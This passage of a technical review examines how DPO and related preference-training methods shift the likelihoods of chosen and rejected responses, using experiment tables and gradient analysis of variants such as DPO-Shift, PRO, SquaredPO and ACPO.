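| Mistral-7B | ARC-Challenge | 60.0% | 66.3% | 81.2% |
| Mistral-7B | HellaSwag | 83.2% | 84.7% | 96.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | ARC-Challenge | 52.2% | 54.9% | 73.2% |
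| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | HellaSwag | 73.1% | 72.5% | 90.7% |

Most of the gain came from very few wrong answers. On ARC-Challenge, increasing the number of wrong answers from 64 to 128 raised Mistral's accuracy by nearly 15 percentage points, while each doubling of the correct examples added less than one point on average. Likra also did about as well when the untrained base model replaced the copy trained on correct answers. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the base model already had most of the knowledge it needed, since wrong answers to a few hundred questions can't teach it the right answers to other questions.

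Plausible wrong answers worked best, but unrelated ones also helped. When the wrong answers to science questions were unrelated text from HellaSwag, accuracy reached 70%, compared with 66% from correct answers alone. This may be because a copy of the model trained on mismatched text learns how likely an answer is regardless of the question, so subtracting its score leaves the part that depends on the question.

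Hamdan and Yuret then tracked how the likelihoods of test answers changed. Training on correct answers made correct answers more likely and irrelevant text less likely, but it barely lowered the likelihood of the most plausible wrong answers. Training on wrong answers made wrong answers much more likely and correct ones less likely, although that copy's training included no answers marked as correct.

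Right and wrong answers did not move together here, although they often do under DPO. The answers were only a few words long and shared little text, which may have weakened the link between them. Hamdan and Yuret also trained each copy on one kind of answer at a time, so no training step pushed two responses in opposite directions.

These results give reason to expect that rejected responses provide preference training with information that SFT lacks. They also mean that a model may be able to tell good responses from bad ones even when their likelihoods overlap. But the large gains depend on comparing two models, and Likra can't easily generate text. The experiments did not include DPO, so they don't show whether it would turn a single model's ability to tell good from bad into two separate groups of likelihoods.

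### Why likelihoods make weaker reward models

DPO's implicit reward is also a ratio of two models' likelihoods, so a DPO-trained model can serve as a reward model. It usually generalises worse than an explicit reward model, which computes its score from the hidden state with an added output layer, even though both kinds can start from the same language model and use the same preference pairs and loss. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) investigated why and found that implicit reward models depend more on the particular words in a response.

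To see why in a simplified case, suppose each response is a single token and training changes only the output layer. An explicit model scores a response y as u · h_y, where h_y is the hidden state after the model has read the response. Training it to prefer "Yes" to "No" moves u in the direction h_Yes − h_No. If "Yeah" has a hidden state similar to that of "Yes", the score of "Yeah" rises too, even though it was not in the training data.

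An implicit reward model scores a token by its probability, which depends on that token's own output vector. If the hidden states are held fixed, training on the same pair changes only the vectors for "Yes" and "No". Every other token's log-probability shifts by the same amount because the probabilities are rescaled, so "Yeah" and "Nope" get equal implicit rewards and the model can't rank them. Real training also changes the hidden states, so preferences can spread to similar text, which fits Ren and Sutherland's results with rephrased responses.

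In experiments by Razin, Lin and colleagues, implicit reward models did worse than explicit ones when the wording of responses changed, but about as well or better when the subject changed. Good and bad held-out responses can therefore separate in an explicit model's scores but overlap in implicit rewards, even if both models were trained on the same preference data.

The researchers also reject the common explanation that an implicit model must learn to write good responses before it can recognise them. They prove that it can learn to rank responses correctly without becoming able to generate the correct ones. For example, if training raises a correct response's probability from 10⁻³⁰ to 10⁻²⁸ and leaves a wrong one's unchanged, the implicit rewards rank the two correctly, but the model will still almost never write the correct one.

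### Does DPO remove the source of bad outputs?

Some studies have looked for the internal change that makes models produce less toxic text after preference training. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Lee, Bai and colleagues examined GPT-2 Medium and Llama-2-7B before and after DPO. They first identified vectors inside the network that make toxic words more likely when particular neurons are active. They then trained the models to prefer non-toxic continuations over toxic ones.

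DPO made the models less toxic but hardly changed those vectors. Small changes elsewhere shifted the hidden states so that the neurons were less active. Lee and colleagues concluded that training had bypassed the ability to produce toxic text rather than removed it. They could bring the toxicity back by strengthening the inputs to a few of the neurons.

*Beyond Toxic Neurons*, by Yang, Sondej and colleagues, challenged part of this explanation later in 2024. They replaced activations in one version of the model with those from the other to measure how much each group of neurons contributed. Lower activation of the toxic neurons accounted for less than half of the reduction in toxicity. Most of it came from small shifts across many neurons, some promoting toxicity less and others opposing it more. On this account, the bypass is spread over much of the network, but this is not evidence that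 training deleted the toxic vectors.

Downweighting is a change in the probabilities of responses, whereas a bypass is a mechanism inside the network that can produce such a change. A small shift in hidden states can lower a toxic response's probability by a factor of a thousand or a trillion, and in either case non-toxic responses may become more or less likely. A bypass does imply that the separation may be fragile, since a small change to the weights can make the bad responses likely again.

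## Can training raise the good responses too, and does that help?

Modified versions of DPO can keep chosen responses from losing probability, and some make them more likely than they were under the reference model. In most published measurements, though, the gap between chosen and rejected responses still comes mostly from the rejected ones becoming less likely. Models that assign chosen responses a higher probability also don't reliably give better answers.

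### Rewarding the chosen response's likelihood

The most direct remedy adds the SFT loss on the chosen response to the preference loss:

loss = −log σ(margin) + λ × [−log p(y_w | x) / |y_w|],

where |y_w| is the number of tokens in the chosen response and λ sets the weight of the added term. With ordinary DPO, lowering both responses by the same amount costs nothing. Here it raises the loss, because the chosen response has become less likely.

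Several other methods try to keep the chosen response from becoming less likely. DPO-Positive adds a penalty whenever the chosen response is less likely than it was under the reference model. Cal-DPO pulls implicit rewards towards fixed targets. One version of anchored preference optimisation rewards raising the probability of the chosen response separately from lowering that of the rejected one.

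An anchor can keep the likelihood of the chosen response steady without raising it. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B with an SFT term at a λ of 0.5 across eight random seeds. Most of the 549 training pairs matched a detailed answer about a company's financial filings with a shortened copy that left out the numbers and dates. The rest paired a correct software command with one that named the wrong tool.

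Yuan measured rewards as changes in log-probability per token. The average chosen reward stayed between −0.072 and +0.052 nats at every checkpoint, while the average rejected reward fell to −14.2. At the end of training, the model was about 1.5 million times less likely to write a typical token of a rejected response, and hardly more likely to write one from a chosen response. The rejected responses accounted for at least 96% of the margin between chosen and rejected rewards. The average margin was 6.98 on held-out pairs and 7.12 on training pairs, so memorisation can't explain the separation.

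The change came almost entirely from making the rejected responses less likely, even though two separate parts of the training pushed the model to make the chosen responses more likely. Yuan ran no comparison without the SFT term, so we can't tell whether that term kept the chosen responses from becoming less likely. The chosen responses may also have had little room to become more likely, because GPT-4o-mini wrote both the detailed chosen responses and the examples used to train the starting model.

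The size of the fall in the rejected reward depends on whether it is measured with compressed weights. The figure of −14.2 comes from Yuan's training run, which used weights compressed to four bits. With the same trained additions on the uncompressed model, the rejected reward works out at about −5.9, and the chosen reward was still close to zero at the end of training.

The anchor also didn't protect good responses outside the preference data. Yuan measured how the uncompressed model's log-probability of the correct answer changed on three tasks with exact answers.

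| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in correct answer, nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting details from a filing | 97.5% | 97.0% | −0.15 |
| Writing a software command | 98.8% | 95.2% | −1.04 |
| Choosing one of five labels for a question | 93.8% | 63.6% | −1.47 |

On the extraction task, Yuan also scored wrong answers in the right format. Their log-probability fell by 0.34 to 0.47 nats per token, depending on the seed, while that of correct answers fell by 0.10 to 0.23. Training widened the gap between right and wrong answers on a task that the preference data did not cover, but it made both less likely.

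The labelling task shows that a model can get worse even while the chosen responses stay about as likely. Partway through training, the model often invented labels in the right style, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2", instead of using one of the five allowed. Yuan doesn't attribute this to the rejected responses becoming less likely, because the SFT term and the training signal to make the chosen responses more likely also changed the same weights.

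### Weakening the push on rejected responses

If the rejected response drags the chosen one down, training could push on it less. Yang and colleagues do this in DPO-Shift by multiplying the rejected response's implicit reward by a number f between 0 and 1:

loss = −log σ(r_w − f × r_l),

where r_w and r_l are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. An f of 1 gives ordinary DPO.

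The effect of one small step follows from the gradients of the two log-probabilities, g_w and g_l:

chosen change ≈ C (‖g_w‖² − f g_w · g_l)

rejected change ≈ C (g_w · g_l − f ‖g_l‖²).

In the earlier example, the chosen gradient has a norm of 1, the rejected gradient has a norm of 3, and the cosine between them is 0.5. The changes, in units of C, are as follows.

| f | Chosen change | Rejected change | Change in gap |
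|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −0.50 | −7.50 | +7.00 |
| 0.95 | −0.43 | −7.05 | +6.63 |
| 0.8 | −0.20 | −5.70 | +5.50 |
| 0.5 | +0.25 | −3.00 | +3.25 |

Yang and colleagues state this trade-off as a theorem. Compared with a DPO step from the same weights, a DPO-Shift step changes the chosen log-probability by an amount proportional to

(1 − f) × g_w · g_l,

and changes the gap by an amount proportional to

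(1 − f) × (g_w · g_l − ‖g_l‖²).

When the two gradients point in broadly similar directions, g_w · g_l is positive, and the term for the gap is negative unless the chosen gradient is much longer than the rejected one. For the SFT version of Llama 3-8B, g_w · g_l was positive for 71.4% of held-out UltraFeedback pairs, and the term for the gap was negative for 81.7%. The average decrease in the gap was several times the average gain for the chosen response.

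The theorem describes one step, and it is exact only while both losses give the pair the same weight, as they do at the start of training. Over a whole run, a small change in f can matter far more than the table suggests. If both responses lose 100 nats of log-probability, the expression inside σ is unchanged when f is 1 but falls by 5β when f is 0.95. At 0.95, the joint fall therefore raises the loss, and training can lower the loss by reversing it.

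When the coefficient f is above 1, making the good and bad responses less likely together lowers the loss, and the model can keep lowering it this way without limit. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3-8B with f set to 1.05, and the model soon produced unreadable text. At an f of 1, the same joint fall leaves the loss unchanged. That a 5% increase was enough to cause a collapse is unusually direct evidence that this matters in practice.

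DPO-Shift treats every rejected response alike, including those that the model still writes quite often. Mouiche and Bahi instead use a separate multiplier, or gate, for each pair:

gate = σ(50 × (s − 0.1)),

where s is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the rejected response's tokens. If s is 0.2, the gate is 0.99 and training is close to ordinary DPO. At 0.1 the gate is 0.5, and at 0.05 it is 0.08. Another version sets s by the response's least likely tokens, and its gate never falls below 0.44.

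The gate also keeps the gradient on the chosen response from shrinking as much. Suppose the chosen response's log-probability is unchanged, the rejected response's has fallen by 30 nats, and β is 0.1. Ordinary DPO gives the pair a weight of σ(−3), or 0.047. With a gate of 0.1, the weight is σ(−0.3), or 0.43, which makes the gradient on the chosen response about nine times as large.

Mouiche and Bahi compared their gate with other remedies, including the fixed-gap loss IPO, on Pythia-410M and HH-RLHF, using held-out data. The table gives average changes from the SFT model in nats. The change in rejected responses is calculated from the other columns.

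| Method | Chosen | Rejected | Gap | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −26.35 | +14.45 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.60 | −25.41 | +14.81 | −25.07 |
| IPO | −0.95 | −9.43 | +8.48 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | −6.74 | +7.77 | −3.02 |
| Gate set by average token | +1.17 | −7.31 | +8.48 | −1.42 |
| Gate set by least likely tokens | +1.30 | −7.60 | +8.90 | −3.86 |

Cal-DPO and both gates made the chosen responses slightly more likely instead of less likely, but the fall in the likelihood of the rejected responses still accounted for about 85% of the gap between the two. That gap was much narrower than with DPO, as the trade-off predicts. The difference between chosen responses and unrelated text also grew less, by 2.6 nats with the first gate compared with 15.7 with DPO. Mouiche and Bahi regard the smaller fall in the likelihood of unrelated text as healthier, although a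 good model should make such text less likely.

### A larger rise in vision-language models

The largest reported rise comes from models that answer questions about images. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, also multiply the rejected reward by a changing number, which they calculate as

[r_w − δ(|y_w| + |y_l|)] / r_l,

with δ at 0.1. In practice they keep it between 0.3 and 0.95. The idea is to set a target margin that grows with the length of the two responses, and to ease the push on the rejected response once the margin passes that target.

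Suppose the chosen reward is +10 and the rejected reward is −20. A pair with 200 tokens in total has a target of 20, so the multiplier is 0.5. A pair with 300 tokens or more has not passed its target, and its multiplier is 0.95. So on long responses, ACPO at this stage is much the same as DPO-Shift with an f of 0.95.

Huang and colleagues trained InternVL3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters for one pass over about 320,000 private preference pairs. The reward settled near +10 for chosen responses and near −20 for rejected ones, compared with about +2 and −25 under ordinary DPO. With β at 0.1, rewards of +10 and −20 mean that the log-probability of a chosen response rose by 100 nats and that of a rejected one fell by 200.

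About a third of ACPO's margin came from the rise of the chosen responses, compared with 7% for DPO and almost none in Yuan's experiment. ACPO therefore made the chosen responses more likely as well as making the rejected ones less likely. Training lasted one pass, so repeated exposure to the same pairs is unlikely to explain this result.

The data must explain part of the contrast with other experiments. For many image descriptions, the chosen response came from GPT-4o rather than the model in training. Such responses have more room to rise than the model's own best samples, because a response can gain 100 nats only if its log-probability starts below −100. On these data, the chosen reward also ended above zero under ordinary DPO, after rising early and then declining, so Huang and colleagues' description of a collapse in both likelihoods is too strong. Both methods used the same pairs,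 so the difference between +2 and +10 comes from the loss.

### Changing the penalty for leaving the reference model

Another approach goes back to the RLHF objective and replaces its KL penalty. Many measures of the difference between two models have the form

Σ p_ref(y) × h(p(y) / p_ref(y)),

where h is a chosen function and the sum covers all responses. The KL divergence uses h(t) = t log t. Writing h′ for the derivative of h, and t_w and t_l for the ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, the preference loss becomes

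loss = −log σ(β h′(t_w) − β h′(t_l)).

Pipano and colleagues argue that c, the value of t at which h is lowest, matters. They show that the same loss also fits a weaker objective, which applies the penalty only to responses in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as those in it, the best model for this weaker objective gives every response in the dataset at most c times its reference probability. For the KL divergence, c is 1/e, so this model gives both chosen and rejected responses at most 37% of their reference probability.

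Pipano and colleagues' alternative, SquaredPO, uses h(t) = (log t)² / 2, which is lowest at t = 1. The limit is then the reference probability. This removes the forced fall but doesn't guarantee a rise. They note that their condition is necessary but not sufficient for preventing displacement.

The formula also gives little reward for raising a chosen response. In SquaredPO, h′(t) is (log t)/t, which peaks at 0.37 when t is e, a rise of 1 nat. Raising the chosen response further increases the loss. With β at 0.01, the value Pipano and colleagues used, a rejected response that falls by 3.4 nats adds 1 to the expression inside σ, while a rise in the chosen response can add at most 0.004. DPO would need a gap of 100 nats to add 1.

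SquaredPO can therefore reach a low loss with small changes in probability, nearly all of them to rejected responses. In the experiments, chosen summaries still became less likely, but the drop was far smaller than with DPO.

Proximalized Preference Optimization (PRO) keeps the KL penalty and repairs the way DPO estimates it. Guo and colleagues had traced the loss's indifference to joint falls to a regulariser that covers only the labelled pairs. To cover all responses cheaply, they treat everything outside the labelled data as one large response H, with the probability

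p(H | x) = 1 − Σ p(y | x),

where the sum runs over the labelled responses. For preference pairs, one version of the method amounts to DPO with extra comparisons, in which every labelled response ties with H.

With long answers, H has almost all the probability both before and after training, so its implicit reward is practically zero. A tie with H therefore pulls each labelled response's implicit reward towards zero. Suppose there is one long pair, β is 0.1, and the loss divides its weight equally between the labelled responses and H. At the minimum, the chosen response's implicit reward r satisfies

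σ(−2r) = σ(r) − σ(−r),

and the rejected response's reward is −r. The solution is an r of about 0.53, so the chosen response rises by 5.3 nats and the rejected one falls by 5.3.

In theory, this is the clearest case of a loss that raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other by the same amount. This is possible because long responses start with so little probability that raising one's log-probability by 5 nats takes almost no probability from the rest. A real network would not reach the exact minimum, since an update to one response also changes the probabilities of others. Guo and colleagues report that PRO did make preferred responses more likely in training.

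### Do likelier chosen responses mean better answers?

The DPO-Shift experiments are a good test because Yang and colleagues varied only one number, f. Chosen responses ended up more likely when f was lower. The table gives MT-Bench scores out of 10.

| Training | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.7 | 6.50 | 6.58 |
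| DPO-Shift, f = 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| DPO | 6.51 | 6.88 |

The settings that did the most to keep chosen responses likely gave the worst results of any preference training. Even setting f to 0.95 left held-out chosen responses far more likely than DPO did, but neither Llama nor Qwen scored higher than it did with DPO. Yang and colleagues also tried versions that changed f during training. Of all 16 variants, seven beat DPO with Llama and three beat it with Qwen, but many of the differences are small for a test of 80 tasks.

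DPO-Shift did better in head-to-head comparisons with DPO when f was close to 1. But the judge model was given the dataset's chosen response and took into account how close each answer came to it. A model that still assigns high probability to chosen responses has an advantage on such a test, whether or not its answers are more useful. Huang and colleagues used a similar test for ACPO, with the chosen response as the standard.

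Their benchmark results are less open to this objection. POPE measures whether a model claims to see objects that are not in an image.

| Training | POPE, 14B model | POPE, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 88.5 | 88.8 |
| DPO | 86.9 | 86.9 |
| IPO | 88.7 | 85.6 |
| DPO-Shift | 89.0 | 86.9 |
| ACPO | 89.2 | 89.3 |

ACPO had the largest rise in chosen reward and the best scores. But IPO hardly changed the chosen reward, and with the larger model it still ended slightly above the starting score. With that model, avoiding damage seems to have mattered more than raising the chosen reward. The smaller model's results fit Huang and colleagues' account better, since only ACPO improved on the starting score.

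SquaredPO shows that training can avoid damaging a model without improving it much. In Pipano and colleagues' summarisation test, models trained with it won 50.8%, 50.6% and 51.0% of comparisons with the original model after one, two and four passes over the data. DPO's win rate started slightly higher but fell steeply. After one pass, the two methods also scored almost the same on general benchmarks, with MT-Bench scores of 7.924 and 7.925. Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings and didn't tune them for SquaredPO, so tuning might improve its results.

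PRO has the strongest results in favour of controlling likelihoods. Guo and colleagues trained a Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback and took each method's best result over several values of β.

| Test | SFT only | DPO | PRO on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected win rate | 8.7% | 18.4% | 20.2% |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate | 4.3% | 19.8% | 19.6% |
| MT-Bench | 4.87 | 5.52 | 6.06 |
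| IFEval, following exact instructions | 2.4 | 19.2 | 29.0 |
| ARC, science questions | 51.5 | 61.8 | 61.3 |

The gains are large on instruction-following and small or absent elsewhere. PRO also limits how far probability can move to unlabelled responses, so the experiment can't show that making preferred responses more likely caused the improvement. In another experiment, with Pythia-6.9B on HH-RLHF, answers grew much longer and the win rate fell as DPO training went on, while length and win rate stayed steady with PRO.

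Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that neither a higher likelihood of better responses nor a wider gap in likelihood between better and worse ones necessarily improved performance, and that both could go with worse results. Higher likelihood went with better recall of facts, while slightly lower likelihood went with more varied outputs. Yuan cites a broader comparison of altered losses by Xiaoyi Li (2026), in which none of 20 DPO variants beat ordinary DPO after a correction for multiple tests.

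The theory explains why the link is weak. When chosen responses are only the better of two samples from the reference model, their average log-probability can hardly rise, and forcing it up keeps the model close to answers it should move away from. Raising the probability of chosen responses makes more sense when they come from elsewhere and are better than what the model already writes, as with GPT-4o's image descriptions. It also makes sense when only a few answers are correct, because the model then has no better alternative to move towards.

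### Can a model learn mainly from bad answers?

If raising chosen responses isn't always necessary, a model might learn almost entirely from rejected ones. Guo and colleagues came close to testing this with a version of PRO that uses single responses labelled desired or undesired. They discarded 99% of the desired responses in HH-RLHF, leaving about one for every 100 undesired ones, and trained Pythia-6.9B on the remaining data.

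With the settings that had worked best on the full data, the model's answers beat the dataset's preferred responses only 5.57% of the time, and it produced many repeated and meaningless tokens. KTO, another method for single labels, reached 22.56%. Guo and colleagues then strengthened PRO's regulariser sevenfold, and the win rate rose to 57.21%, above the 53.37% reached with the full dataset. A model can learn from very unbalanced data if training keeps it close enough to the reference.

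The model was still learning from good answers as well as bad ones. PRO scores each response by subtracting the average label from its own label, which is +½ if the response is desired and −½ if it is undesired. With one desired response for every 100 undesired ones, a desired response scores +0.99 and an undesired one scores −0.0099. Each desired response therefore counts 100 times as much as an undesired one, so the two groups have equal total weight.

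### Lowering the model's own errors

On tasks with checkable answers, reinforcement learning can use the model's own samples. The model writes an answer, a program checks it, and training adjusts the answer's probability. Making wrong answers less likely in this way has a different effect from making rejected responses in a fixed dataset less likely.

Suppose each answer to a question has its own adjustable score, wrong answers get a reward of −1 and correct ones get 0. Correct samples then cause no update at all. Averaged over the model's samples, a step of size ε changes the scores by

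correct answer: +ε × p(answer) × P(wrong)

wrong answer: −ε × p(answer) × P(correct),

where P(wrong) and P(correct) are the total probabilities of wrong and correct answers. Rewards of +1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones give exactly the same average step, because adding 1 to every reward changes nothing on average. Lowering the probability of all errors is the same goal as raising the probability of correct answers, since the two must sum to one.

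The table shows why it matters which wrong answers training makes less likely. The correct answer starts at 0.15, below two of the wrong ones. In the third column, training takes a unit step against wrong answer C alone, as it might if a fixed dataset contained that answer. The last column uses the average step over the model's own samples.

| Answer | Before | Lowering C alone | Lowering sampled errors |
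|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.15 | 0.122 | 0.176 |
| Wrong A | 0.50 | 0.579 | 0.478 |
| Wrong B | 0.30 | 0.285 | 0.295 |
| Wrong C | 0.05 | 0.014 | 0.051 |

Lowering the rare answer C shifts probability to the most likely answer, and the correct answer becomes less likely. This is called the squeezing effect. Sampling the answers from the model avoids this because the model writes its likely errors most often, so training pushes those down hardest. A single step can still make another error more likely. A unit step against A alone raises the probability of the correct answer to 0.186, but it raises B even more, to 0.433. The model then writes B more often, so later steps push B down.

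Training raises the correct answer quickly only if that answer is already reasonably likely. The average upward push on it is proportional to its probability, so at 0.001 it receives almost none, and most of the probability taken from one error goes to other errors. The total rise is also limited. If the correct answer starts at a probability of 0.15, its log-probability can rise by at most 1.9 nats, while the log-probabilities of wrong answers can keep falling.

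Experiments support the idea that negative feedback is enough in mathematics. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained models only to make their own wrong answers less likely. The trained models were more accurate than the originals, whether they had one try at a problem or many, and often matched models trained with standard methods that also reward correct answers. Training only on correct answers improved accuracy on the first try but gave worse results over many tries, because the outputs became less varied.

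In the simple model, the average step is the same for both kinds of feedback, so this difference must come from features of real training that the simple model leaves out, such as small numbers of samples and several updates on the same batch. Rewarding one sampled solution takes probability from every other solution, including correct ones. Penalizing a wrong solution moves probability from it to all the others in proportion to their current scores, which helps keep different correct solutions available.

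Accuracy over repeated tries measures how often correct answers appear, not how likelihoods are distributed. The researchers in this section don't report testing whether that distribution has two peaks, either with fixed pairs or with the model's own answers. Such a test would be fairly easy to run on one question with many graded samples.

Preference training can make good responses less likely even when the model wrote them itself. In the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, the models wrote all the responses, but most pairs contained two refusals, and training made one of them less likely although it was a good answer. Tasks with checkable answers avoid this problem because a sample counts as bad only if it is wrong, not because another sample was better. The benefits that Tajwar and colleagues found from sampling and from making some responses less likely therefore depend on labeling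 bad responses correctly.
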